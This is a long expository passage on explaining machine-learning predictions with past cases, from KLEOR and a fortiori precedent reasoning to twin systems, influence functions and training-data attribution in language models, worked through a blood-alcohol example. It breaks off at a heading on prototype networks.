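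LID uses its descriptions to select cases, so they accurately describe how it reached its label. k-NN selects neighbours by distance, so if a developer wrote a similar description afterwards, it would summarise what the neighbours share without explaining why they were chosen. When the distance is between latent representations, even a summary has to use information other than the latent numbers, because those numbers have no names.

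## Which past case supports a label best

LID changes how a system selects its cases. Other researchers have kept the classifier unchanged and looked for a better case to show after it assigns a label.

Driver A is the stored driver most similar to the query driver, but his record only weakly supports her label. He weighed 6 kg less than she does and drank one unit more. Both differences made him more likely to be over the limit, so she can reasonably object that his result proves little about her.

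Suppose the case base also contains driver F, who weighed 86 kg, drank 8 units with lunch and was over the limit. He weighed 6 kg more than she does and drank one unit less, so he was less likely than her to be over, yet he was. F is a much better argument than A, but his similarity to her is also exactly 0.95, because the formula counts the size of each difference and ignores its direction.

F is a marginal case because he lies between the query and the decision boundary. To persuade her that she was under the limit, the system would instead need the record of a driver who was lighter, drank more or ate less than she did, and still passed.

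### Explanation-oriented retrieval

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, proposed choosing the displayed case with a separate formula. The classifier first assigns a label c to the query Q in the usual way. The system then scores each stored case X by its explanation utility, which Cummins and Bridge write as

$$U(X,Q,c)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_a w_a\,u_a(X_a,Q_a,c)}{\sum_a w_a} & \text{if } X \text{ has label } c\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

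This has the same form as the similarity formula, but u_a depends on the direction of the difference. A domain expert draws one curve per feature for each label. On the curve for alcohol and the label "over", a stored driver who drank less than the query driver scores high, and the score declines gently as the gap widens. A stored driver who drank more scores lower as the excess grows. The label "under" reverses this preference.

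Suppose the expert's curves give a driver 0.95 for drinking one unit less than the query and 0.6 for drinking one unit more. Suppose they also give 0.9 for weighing 6 kg more and 0.5 for weighing 6 kg less. With the usual weights and matching meals, F's utility is (2 × 0.95 + 0.9 + 1) / 4 = 0.95 and A's is (2 × 0.6 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.675, so the system shows F.

Cummins and Bridge report that an expert compared the case chosen by Doyle and colleagues' method with the nearest case nine times, and preferred the method's more marginal case eight times. In the exception, the nearest case was identical to the query. This makes sense, because no one can object that an identical driver differs from the one being classified. Still, nine judgements by one person are weak evidence.

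The method also needs a lot of expert work. Five features and two labels require ten curves, and the right shape varies between subjects. For bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, doctors wanted the utility of a past patient to drop sharply as the difference in age grew.

### KLEOR

Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR to find marginal cases without any curves. It uses only the similarity measure that the classifier already has, together with the nearest miss, the stored case most similar to the query among those with a different label. The decision boundary must lie somewhere between the query and the nearest miss, so a case with the query's label that is close to the nearest miss should be marginal. KLEOR has three variants:

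- Sim-Miss shows the case with the query's label that is most similar to the nearest miss.
- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only cases that are more similar to the query than the nearest miss is.
- Attr-Sim applies that test to each feature separately. It keeps the cases that pass on the most features and shows the one most similar to the nearest miss.

Suppose that drivers differ only in how much they drank. Stored drivers with 6, 8 and 11 units were over the limit, and those with 2 and 5 units were under. The query is a driver who drank 10 units, and the classifier labels her "over". The nearest case is the driver with 11 units, but she drank less than that, so this case alone doesn't show that she is over the limit. The nearest miss is the driver with 5 units, and Sim-Miss shows the over-the-limit driver closest to that miss, who drank 6. This is a much better argument for the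 label, because she drank more than someone who was already over the limit.

Sim-Miss goes wrong if the case base also contains an unusual driver who was over the limit after 4.5 units. It picks him because he is closer to the nearest miss than the driver with 6 units is, even though he is on the far side of the miss from the query. Global-Sim rejects him because he is 5.5 units from the query and the nearest miss is only 5 units away.

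A different exception can make all the variants choose a poor supporting case. If we replace the odd driver with one who drank 10.5 units and was under the limit, the query's three nearest neighbours are the drivers with 10.5, 11 and 8 units. The label is still "over", but the nearest miss is now the driver with 10.5. The "over" case closest to that miss is the driver with 11 units, who is a poor case to support the label. Cummins and Bridge therefore require the miss to be farther from the nearest case with the query's label than the query is. The driver with 10.5 units fails this test and the driver with 5 passes, so Sim-Miss again shows the driver with 6. All three variants use this corrected miss.

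The variants still have a weakness. In the original table of five drivers, which doesn't include F, the nearest miss is B and all three variants choose A. But the query's 80 kg lies between A's 74 kg and B's 92 kg, and her 9 units lie between A's 10 and B's 8, so A is on the wrong side of her for both features. Cummins and Bridge mistakenly state that, for a numeric feature, Attr-Sim's test is equivalent to requiring a value between the query's and the miss's. The test compares only distances, so A's weight passes because it is 6 kg from the query's and B's is 12 kg away, even though B's is in the opposite direction. All three variants choose F if he is added to the case base, but without him they show A and don't warn that no marginal case exists.

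### What the judges preferred

Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on data that researchers had collected in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. The data records the weight, gender, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, last meal and breathalyser result of 127 people. Cummins and Bridge repeatedly split it into a case base of 85 people and a query set of the other 42, for 4,200 queries in total. When a method found no suitable case, it used the nearest case with the query's label.

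They then showed pairs of cases to 30 staff and students of their department. Each person saw a query, its label and two cases that different methods had chosen, and picked the case that better convinced them of the label. Each person made six comparisons, one for every pairing of the four methods, for a total of 180. Each method appeared in 90 of them.

| Method | Wins | Losses | No preference | Fell back on the nearest case |
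|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | 61 | 24 | 5 | 20% of queries |
| Attr-Sim | 57 | 27 | 6 | 24% |
| Global-Sim | 36 | 47 | 7 | 41% |
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | 14 | 70 | 6 | 5% |

People preferred Sim-Miss to the older method by 27 to 2, and split 14 to 14 between Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim. Sixteen of the 30 people had already heard about marginal cases from the researchers, but the others had similar preferences and chose Sim-Miss over the older method by 13 to 1. Cummins and Bridge were surprised at how badly the older method did. They acknowledge that their utility curves may have been wrong for this subject, in which case finding the right ones would take even more expert work.

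The experiment left out every query for which either method had fallen back on the nearest case. It therefore compared four ways of looking for a marginal case, and adds little to the expert's nine judgements on whether marginal cases are better than nearest ones. Later evidence on that question is mixed. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* that people in a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues favoured marginal cases for decisions about bronchiolitis, but not for the other two subjects, blood alcohol and an e-clinic. Doyle and colleagues suspected that bronchiolitis is more complex, so it is less obvious which way each feature counts.

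The classifier had also labelled every query in the KLEOR experiment correctly, so the judges' choices measure how well a case persuades people of a true label, but not whether it would help them notice a false one. The methods search only among cases that share the predicted label, so if the classifier wrongly labels a driver "over", KLEOR still searches for the most convincing "over" case.

The displayed case may also have played no part in the decision. In the example of the driver who passed after 10.5 units, the classifier counted the votes of the drivers with 10.5, 11 and 8 units, but KLEOR showed the driver with 6. Cummins and Bridge concede that this makes the explanation less faithful to the classifier, but they do not consider this a major loss. That is reasonable if the aim is justification, but the explanation would mislead a user who wants transparency.

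### When a precedent settles the label

F's record can do more than persuade. Give each feature a direction, so that drinking more, weighing less and eating less all count towards "over". Let f be 1 for a driver who is over the limit and 0 for one who is not, and assume that moving one feature towards "over" never changes f from 1 to 0. Take a stored driver p who was over, and a query x who is at least as far towards "over" as p on every feature. Change p's values into x's one feature at a time, through the steps p₀ = p, p₁ and so on up to pₙ = x. Then

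$$1=f(p_0)\le f(p_1)\le\dots\le f(p_n)=f(x),$$
$$\text{and } f(x)\le 1,\ \text{so } f(x)=1.$$

The past case was over the limit on weaker evidence, so the query must be over it too. This a fortiori argument assumes monotonicity, meaning that increasing a feature can only push the result one way. It uses no feature weights or ranges, so it doesn't depend on how the designer chose to measure similarity.

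F settles the label for the driver who weighs 80 kg and drank 9 units, but none of the original five drivers does. A and C were lighter than her and drank more. E was heavier, but he drank 16 units and ate only a snack. B and D passed, but neither settles that she would pass, since B was heavier than her and drank less, and D drank only 3 units. The k-NN classifier still labels her, because a vote always produces a label.

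If monotonicity holds and the records are correct, a precedent like F proves that the label "over" is right, so a wrong "over" label can never have one. A system could therefore tell the user whether it had found such a precedent or only a similar case. But these precedents become rarer as the number of features grows. If a stored case with the right label were equally likely to be weaker or stronger than the query on each feature, independently of the others, about one in 32 would be weaker on all features when there are five, and about one in 16,000 when there are 14.

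Monotonicity can also fail. Nugent and Cunningham describe how blood alcohol keeps rising for a while after a person stops drinking, then falls, so a longer time since the last drink can mean a higher or a lower level. The notation f(x) also implies that the recorded features determine the result, but two drivers with identical records could get different results if one had been drinking for longer.

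A recording error is especially damaging. Suppose a faulty breathalyser records a 100 kg man as over the limit after 2 units and a full meal. By the a fortiori argument, anyone who weighs no more than him and drank at least 2 units must be over too. Cummins and Bridge warn that erroneous cases tend to lie at the fringes of their class, where both KLEOR and the older method search. Developers can run a program that deletes cases whose neighbours mostly have a different label, but it may also delete correct records of unusual people.

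The proof also works if f is the classifier instead of the breath test. The 14-parameter network is monotone, since drinking more or weighing less can never turn its "over" into "under", and the meal doesn't affect its label. It labels F "over", so it must label the query "over" too. The k-NN classifier is not monotone, because skipping lunch changed its label from "over" to "under". F's record is still a good reason to believe the label "over", but it doesn't guarantee that the k-NN classifier will assign it.

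### Precedent in law

Lawyers argue from weaker precedents too, and researchers in AI and law have formalised how they do it. A common way to describe a case, which *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) uses to test the legal reasoning of language models, is as a set of factors and a winner. Each factor is a type of fact that favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. Let P(x) be the factors in case x that favour the plaintiff, and D(x) those that favour the defendant. In Jeff Horty's result model, a precedent p that the plaintiff won forces the same outcome in a new case x if

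$$P(p)\subseteq P(x)\quad\text{and}\quad D(x)\subseteq D(p).$$

The new case has every factor that helped the earlier plaintiff, and the earlier plaintiff overcame every factor that counts against the new one. This is the argument from F with yes-or-no features. The main difference is that monotonicity is a rule for courts to follow, whereas for drivers it is a claim about the body that may be false.

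When a precedent does not force the outcome, the other side can respond in two ways. Suppose one lawyer cites driver A to argue that the query was over the limit. Her opponent can distinguish the case by pointing out that A weighed less than the query and drank more. He can also offer a counterexample, such as B, who ate the same meal and passed. The first lawyer can then distinguish B, who weighed more and drank less, so neither precedent settles the matter. If she cites F instead, her opponent cannot distinguish him, because every difference between F and the query strengthens her argument.

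In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma apply this style of argument to machine learning by treating the training examples as precedents. Their model handles numeric features as well as yes-or-no factors, and they tested it on three datasets. The explanation gives the user both a similar case and the objections to it. If she saw only the nearest case, she would have to find the objections herself.

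van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, developed the theory further and wrote software that computes its definitions and proves its properties automatically. They ran it on a series of datasets to find out which kinds of data suit the theory. A 2025 doctoral thesis from Utrecht University, also titled *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, extends the work and includes a study of COMPAS, a controversial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

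Precedents can also contradict each other. Suppose the case base contains F and another driver, G, who weighed 78 kg, drank 10 units with lunch and passed. G was lighter than F and drank more, so F's result implies that G should have been over. The query driver is between them in both weight and units drunk, so F's record forces the label "over" for her and G's forces "under".

*When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that Horty's models avoid this problem by assuming that no earlier decision has broken the rule. Real courts do break it, but the legal system can cope because a court with the authority can overrule an earlier decision, and a decision can lose its force if the judges overlooked relevant law. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two conflicting precedents force opposite outcomes in a third case, and concludes that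 the facts alone cannot settle it.

No higher court can settle a conflict between breathalyser records, so a developer who finds F and G in the same case base has to look for a recording error or a missing feature. If F drank his 8 units in one hour and G drank his 10 over six hours, adding the duration of drinking as a feature removes the contradiction, because F is then further towards "over" than G on that feature.

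Someone also has to decide which label each factor favors. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) leaves learning this from past cases to future research. Learning it from data is risky. In the pneumonia records, for example, asthma seemed to protect patients. If doctors had specified that asthma raises the risk of death, the records might have contained contradictions like the one between F and G, and someone might have asked why.

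### What an opposing case adds

A case with the other label can show which feature made the difference. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, describe an 80 kg man who drank 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the alcohol limit. A second man, who differed only in taking an hour and a half to drink the same amount, was under it. A woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units in three hours after a full meal was also under. Comparing the two men points to duration as the cause, while comparing the first man with the woman leaves four possible causes: gender, meal, duration and units.

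Even the first comparison depends on clean data. In *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) attribute a difference in outcome to the features that do not match, unless noise caused it. An unrecorded feature could also cause it.

F and B both drank 8 units and ate lunch, but F, at 86 kg, was over the limit and B, at 92 kg, was under it. If weight affects the result in only one direction and nothing else matters, the boundary for drivers who have 8 units with lunch lies between those two weights. The query, at 80 kg with 9 units, is clearly on F's side.

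Keane and Smyth call an opposing case good if it differs from the query in at most two features. They base this limit on studies of how people learn categories, but say it needs more user testing. In 20 widely used datasets, they compared pairs of cases with different labels. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs met this limit.

That figure overstates the shortage, because a query needs only one good opposing case among the hundreds or thousands available. In the Abalone dataset, the share of good pairs rounds to zero, but when Keane and Smyth treated values within 2% of each other as equal, just over 20% of the cases had a good opposing case. Across the five datasets they studied more closely, an average of about 11% of cases had one with a tolerance of 1–2%, so most queries still lack one.

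Their solution is to construct an opposing case by copying a pattern from a real pair. Suppose the query is a man who weighs 85 kg, drank 7 units in an hour after a snack and was labelled "over". The program works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar stored case that already has a good opposing case, here the 80 kg man who drank for an hour. His opposing case differs only in duration.
2. It keeps the query's own weight, gender, meal and units, and copies the duration of an hour and a half from the opposing case.
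3. It asks the classifier to label the result. If the label is "under", the program shows this constructed case to the user.
4. If the label is still "over", it tries the durations of other drivers who were under the limit, starting with those most similar to the query, until the label changes or it runs out of drivers.

The first three steps raised the average share of queries with a good opposing case from about 11% to just over 40%, and the fourth raised it to almost 94%. Each copied value comes from a real person, so it is more plausible than a random change. But the constructed driver's label comes from the classifier, not a breath test. The case therefore shows where the classifier's output changes, but it is not evidence that waiting would bring a real person under the limit.

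Users may not welcome an opposing case. Gates and colleagues asked 89 people to rate explanations of blood-alcohol predictions on five-point scales. When an opposing case appeared beside the nearest case, people found the nearest case less convincing and trusted the system less. About half of the predictions were wrong, and the participants did not know which, so lower trust may have been appropriate for many of the predictions. The ratings do not measure whether the opposing case helped people spot the errors. In the 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues, opposing cases had little effect overall, but people found them useful when they thought the system's recommendation was wrong.

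### When users cannot see why a case is relevant

F's record supports the label only for someone who knows that a heavier person can usually drink more before going over the limit. Anyone else sees only that F's 86 kg and A's 74 kg are equally close to the query's 80 kg. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham raise this problem in the 2009 version of *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*. They point out that the system finds the case using knowledge of the subject that the user may lack, so she may not see why the case is relevant.

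One system also estimates the effect of each difference. Like Nugent and Cunningham's blood-alcohol system, it fits a simple model around the query. Here the model is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label. The sign of each coefficient shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers that probability. The display can then add that F weighed more than the driver, and that this made F less likely to be over the limit.

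McSherry had earlier built a program, ProCon, that shows users which of a case's features support the label and which count against it. According to Nugent and Cunningham, it gets this information from a single naive Bayes model of the whole training set and may therefore miss features that matter only in combination, a risk that a local model reduces.

In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case Based Reasoning* (2005), Doyle argues that even a well-chosen case is often not enough by itself. His system adds text explaining why the case is suitable, and sometimes why parts of it are not. A hospital in Bakersfield, California, used and evaluated the system during its bronchiolitis season.

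Cummins and Bridge suggest that marginal cases could teach people which way each feature pushes the result. If a user knows that F is more marginal than her own case and sees that he weighed more, she can infer that extra weight counts against being over the limit. But F's record alone doesn't show that he is marginal, so the system has to tell her. She could also draw the wrong conclusion if F differed from her in several ways and only some of them made him more marginal.

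Cases with many features are even harder to compare. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to judge cases with 14 features. They considered hiding the less important features, but worried that users would suspect the system of concealing something.

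## Showing similar training examples for a neural network's prediction

A k-NN classifier labels the driver by a vote among her nearest neighbours, whereas the 14-parameter network labels her without using any stored drivers. A separate program can then search the training data for someone like her, but that search plays no part in producing the network's label, and the driver it finds may have a different label.

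### Dodge's objection

Dodge judges explanations by two standards from Kulesza and colleagues. A sound explanation contains nothing false about the model, and a complete one leaves nothing out. Similar cases are a sound explanation only for k-NN and few other models, so he would restrict them to those. This would rule out most uses, since he estimates from a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, that at most 3.3% of submissions used k-NN.

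Dodge's evidence comes from a model that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. He and his colleagues explained predictions by reporting how many identical people in the training data had reoffended, such as 6 of the 10 people identical to Iliana. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. A k-NN classifier that takes a majority vote avoids this if it shows all k neighbours, because it predicts their majority label.

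A self-refuting explanation can still be useful. If most people with the same record as Iliana did not reoffend, a judge has some reason to doubt the label "will reoffend", whatever model produced it. The mistake is to present these people as the reason for the model's prediction. For example, it can be true that similar drivers were over the limit but false that the network labelled a driver "over" because of them.

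Dodge also notes that developers may not be allowed to show the training data. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because a combination of gender, race, birth date and location can identify a person. Leake accepts that researchers have paid little attention to privacy, but adds that other kinds of explanation can also leak information, such as what a company's model has learned about its market.

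### Leake's four variants

Leake's main reply is that the objection does not apply equally to every display of similar cases. He classifies displays by whether the search for a case uses the factors that the model used, and by whether the system explains why the case is relevant. This gives four variants, which would look like this for the 14-parameter network:

| Search tied to the model? | Relevance explained? | What the driver sees |
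|---|---|---|
| No | No | The nearest driver by the designer's feature weights |
| No | Yes | The same driver, with the designer's weights |
| Yes | No | The nearest driver by weights derived from the network |
| Yes | Yes | The same driver, with the derived weights |

According to Leake, any of the four can help users trust an answer, provided the old case is reliable and similar problems have similar solutions, but only the last two can help them trust the system. He therefore largely agrees with Dodge about the first two, at least for users who want transparency.

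Explaining an untied search can mislead the user further. Suppose the driver skipped lunch. The network still labels her "over", but the designer's weights now select driver D, who passed after 3 units. If the display adds that D matches her in body weight and that neither of them ate, both statements are true, but whether she ate has no effect on the network's label.

### What a display limited to one label hides

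The result of a similarity search depends on which cases the search may return, even when it measures distance between latent representations, which seems to bring it closer to the model. Suppose a network turns each input into two latent numbers and labels it positive if the first is above zero. The query is at (0.1, 0), so the network labels it positive. The nearest training case is at (−0.1, 0), a distance of 0.2, and is negative. If the search may return only positive cases, the nearest is at (1, 0), a distance of 0.9.

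Dodge describes three ways of choosing neighbours, and they give different impressions of this query:

- Show everything within a fixed distance. With a limit of 0.5, the only neighbour is negative, so none of the neighbours support the label.
- Show the nearest k cases, whatever their labels. With k = 1, the user again sees only the negative case.
- Show the nearest k cases that have the predicted label. With k = 1, the user sees the positive case at (1, 0).

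The third display leaves out an opposing case that is more than four times closer to the query, and how close the query is to the decision boundary, even though it looks like the best explanation. The network scores the query 0.1 and the displayed case 1, so the user may think the label is much more secure than it is. KLEOR and explanation-oriented retrieval restrict their searches in the same way.

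The label may still be correct, since the decision boundary runs between the negative case and the query. Showing both cases with their distances would at least let the user see that the query is near the boundary.

### Taking feature weights from the network

Nugent and Cunningham tie the search to the network by deriving the feature weights from a linear model, which they fit to the network's behaviour around each query. The fit has to be local because a network's output can curve, and a line fitted to the whole curve could have the wrong slope at the query.

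Their system also uses the linear model to explain differences between the query and the displayed case. For an 85 kg man who had drunk 4.9 units in an hour, the network predicted an alcohol level of 12. The system displayed an 80 kg man with otherwise identical details whose measured level was 14, with a note that the lighter man's weight had raised his level. This display belongs in the last row of the table because the system uses the linear model's coefficients both to select the case and to explain how it differs from the query.

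The method works well on the 14-parameter network. Near the driver who weighs 80 kg and drank 9 units, the latent number that decides the label rises by 0.3 per unit of alcohol and falls by 0.015 per kilogram of body weight. Over the full ranges of 20 units and 60 kg, alcohol changes the number by 6 and body weight changes it by 0.9, while the meal has no effect. With the sizes of these effects as feature weights, the nearest driver is A whether or not she ate lunch, so the display no longer contradicts the label.

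Other methods derive different weights from the same network. Keane and Kenny describe a measure called sensitivity, which a South Korean group tested from 1999 onwards. Sensitivity is the average change in the network's prediction, over the training set, when one feature is set to zero. Applied to the network's probability of "over" for the five stored drivers, it gives weights of about 0.33 for alcohol, 0.11 for body weight and 0 for the meal. Alcohol counts about three times as much as body weight, compared with almost seven times in the linear model. Sensitivity uses the same weights for every query, and these are based partly on imaginary drivers who weigh 0 kg.

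Both methods correctly ignore the meal, but neither set of numbers is the definitive measure of each feature's importance to the network. The evidence on which type of weighting works better is mixed. The Korean group found that weights specific to each query worked much better than a single set. But they had trained their network to produce those weights instead of predictions, so the method could not explain an existing network. Keane and Kenny report later tests in which LIME, which also fits a linear model around the query, was not appreciably better than popular methods with a single set of weights.

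### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny use the term "twin system" for a network paired with a case-based system in this way. The network makes the prediction, and a separate k-NN search uses information about what the network has learned to find cases in the same training data that explain it. They surveyed 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that met their definition. They say that for a twin system to succeed, the network must be reasonably accurate, the feature weights must reflect it faithfully, and the user must know enough about the subject to relate the case to the query.

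The search can use latent numbers (the values in a network's hidden layers) as well as input features. In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia by finding the past patient with the most similar latent numbers. Such a search treats every latent number alike, even those that barely affect the label. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes Kenny and Keane's method, which multiplies each latent number by the weight that connects it to the predicted class to get its "feature contribution".

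In the example with two latent numbers, the positive score has a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second. Add a positive training case at (0.2, 2):

| Training case | Label | Distance to query | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0) | Negative | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | Positive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 2) | Positive | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The new case is the farthest by ordinary distance but the nearest by contributions, because the network ignores the second number. Comparing contributions is therefore better for showing which cases the network treats alike.

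Keane and colleagues say that their method finds neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the query. This is only a tendency, because without the added case the nearest neighbour would still be negative. The network's label for a neighbour can also differ from the neighbour's recorded label. For example, Driver B passed his breath test, but the 14-parameter network labels him "over", so a display that showed only his test result would make him look like an opposing case.

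Twin systems can suggest why a network made a mistake. In one example from Keane and Kenny, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images looked like 6s but were also labelled 0, which suggests that training on them caused the error.

Some twins follow their network more closely than others. In 2021, Keane and colleagues widened the definition of a twin to include systems that use only the network's predictions, such as Keane and Smyth's method for constructing opposing cases. They concede that an approach that uses so little information about the network will always be approximate.

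### Which training examples are responsible

To confirm that the odd-looking 0s caused the mistake, developers would have to retrain the network without them. Doing this for every training example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Their formula for the influence of a training example z on a query q is

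$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=-\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

L is the loss, and θ̂ is the vector of the network's trained weights. Each gradient, ∇, lists how fast the loss on one example changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂.

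The influence 𝓘 of a training example z is the rate at which the loss on the query changes when z is given slightly more weight in training. A negative value means that more weight on z would lower the loss, so z supports the query's label. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the loss by about −𝓘/n. To explain a prediction when the query's true label is unknown, one can compute the loss with the predicted label.

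The example with latent numbers shows how this differs from similarity. Suppose the earlier layers are fixed and the final layer has one adjustable weight θ, which multiplies the first latent number and currently equals 1. The network turns the score into a probability with softmax, using zero as the score for "negative". H is then a single positive number, the same for both training cases.

| Item | Label | Gradient | Influence on the query |
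|---|---|---|---|
| Query at (0.1, 0) | Positive (predicted) | −0.048 | |
| Case at (−0.1, 0) | Negative | −0.048 | −0.0023 / H |
| Case at (1, 0) | Positive | −0.269 | −0.0128 / H |

The farther case has more than five times as much influence as the nearer one. The negative case also supports the positive label. Training on it raises θ, because a larger θ lowers the scores of points to the left of zero. A larger θ also raises the scores of points to the right of zero, including the query. A user who saw this case in a display of similar examples would naturally count it as evidence against the label.

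A training example can also make a prediction worse even when it has the same label as the test image. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found an image of a 7 that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. The model treated the two images as very different. A measure of pixel overlap alone would have missed this harmful effect.

To test their estimates, they picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit, then retrained a logistic regression without each image in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. They also report a match for a convolutional network, but they tested 100 images and continued training from the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch.

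The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. These assumptions usually don't hold for neural networks. Removing examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a training set contains two copies of a record, deleting one may change almost nothing, even though deleting both would change the predicted label.

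Koh and Liang use influence scores to explain where the model came from. An accurate score can justify saying that a training example helped to produce the label, which similarity alone cannot do. But it does not show how the finished network processes the query or which of the query's features mattered.

### Tests of whether examples reflect the model

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of choosing a training example to display. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and three tests:

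1. Rank the training examples for a query with the trained model, then again with a model whose weights are random. If the rankings are much alike, the method ignores what the model has learned.
2. Check whether the top example has the label that the model predicted.
3. Merge the original classes at random into two larger ones, train on those, and check whether the top example comes from the query's original class. For a cat labelled "animal", for instance, the example should be a cat and not a frog.

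These are the results for four of the methods, with average success rates for the second and third tests:

| Method | Depends on the model? | Same label | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance between last-layer representations | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend measuring similarity by the angle between gradients. Influence functions did badly because a few training examples had very large gradients and ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. Using the angle removes the effect of a gradient's size.

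Only the first test concerns faithfulness to the model, and it is a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the network's weights without showing how the network reached its label. The other two tests measure whether users are likely to find the example plausible. In the latent-point example, the nearest case would fail the second test because it is negative, even though it is correctly identified as the closest to the query.

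The score of 99.6% is also partly due to the formula, which gives the method a built-in advantage in a test of matching labels. A training example's gradient depends on its label, and the query's gradient depends on the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the measure is the product of two factors, one comparing the inputs and the other comparing the prediction errors. The second factor is never negative when the labels match.

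Keane and colleagues instead treat how well a twin's k-NN classifier reproduces the network's predictions as evidence that the classifier has captured how the network decides. Agreement is necessary for this but not sufficient. The k-NN classifier with the designer's weights and the 14-parameter network agree about the driver who ate lunch, but for different reasons, and they disagree only when she skips it. A test set without such drivers would not reveal the difference.

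### Training-data attribution in language models

Estimating how training examples contributed to a model's output is now called training-data attribution, and much of the recent research concerns large language models. The computation required is a serious obstacle. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so even a million weights would give a trillion entries. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) says that most methods need to compute gradients for each query or solve a large system of equations involving H, and proposes running each query through two slightly altered versions of the model instead.

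Researchers also disagree about how well the methods work. A common baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. BM25 ignores the model, so it would fail the first of Hanawa and colleagues' tests. When it wins, it finds texts that state the right fact, but the model may have learned that fact from other texts.

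Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions in a more controlled way. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without the sentences their filters found with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had plausibly made the difference on these questions, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

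The models resembled GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (pieces of text). Removing sentences that used words such as "anymore" in the grammatically required way from the training data cut the largest model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences about facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which suggests that facts are harder to trace to particular sentences.

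They tested three versions of influence functions. With the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", but only up to 30% did for reflexive words such as "himself". BM25 scored 100% on the reflexives. For facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method, which reached 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia.

These figures come from a ranking that compares each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on an incorrect one. Someone asking why a model gave an answer may not know which answer is correct. When the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer alone, they could not recover the reflexives or words like "anymore".

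For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris without France. Only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method may still have worked, since the model may rely partly on how often it has seen a name. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without those sentences. Each model in the study also came from a single training run, and chance differences between runs can affect influence scores.

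Larger models have this problem too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Retraining models of this size is rarely practical, so some researchers use a test that needs less computation. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, using 99,642 passages of text and 500 queries. For each query, the experimenters trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the query's text became. The paper's method, which gives some of the model's parameters more weight than others, consistently beat the unweighted versions.

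This measures the effect of showing the model a passage now, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training. The experimenters also assumed, without checking, that the passages had been part of that training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

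*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. For these models, a high influence estimate is a reason to investigate a training text, but it does not establish that the text was responsible for the answer.

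## Prototype networks, where the same examples can accompany different labels

Twin systems and influence functions search for training examples that might explain a network's label, so someone has to check whether those examples affected the label. Prototype networks seem to make this check unnecessary, because they label an image by comparing it with stored pieces of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Unlike methods that explain a finished network, they write, ProtoPNet gives explanations that are "actually used during classification".

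### How ProtoPNet labels an image

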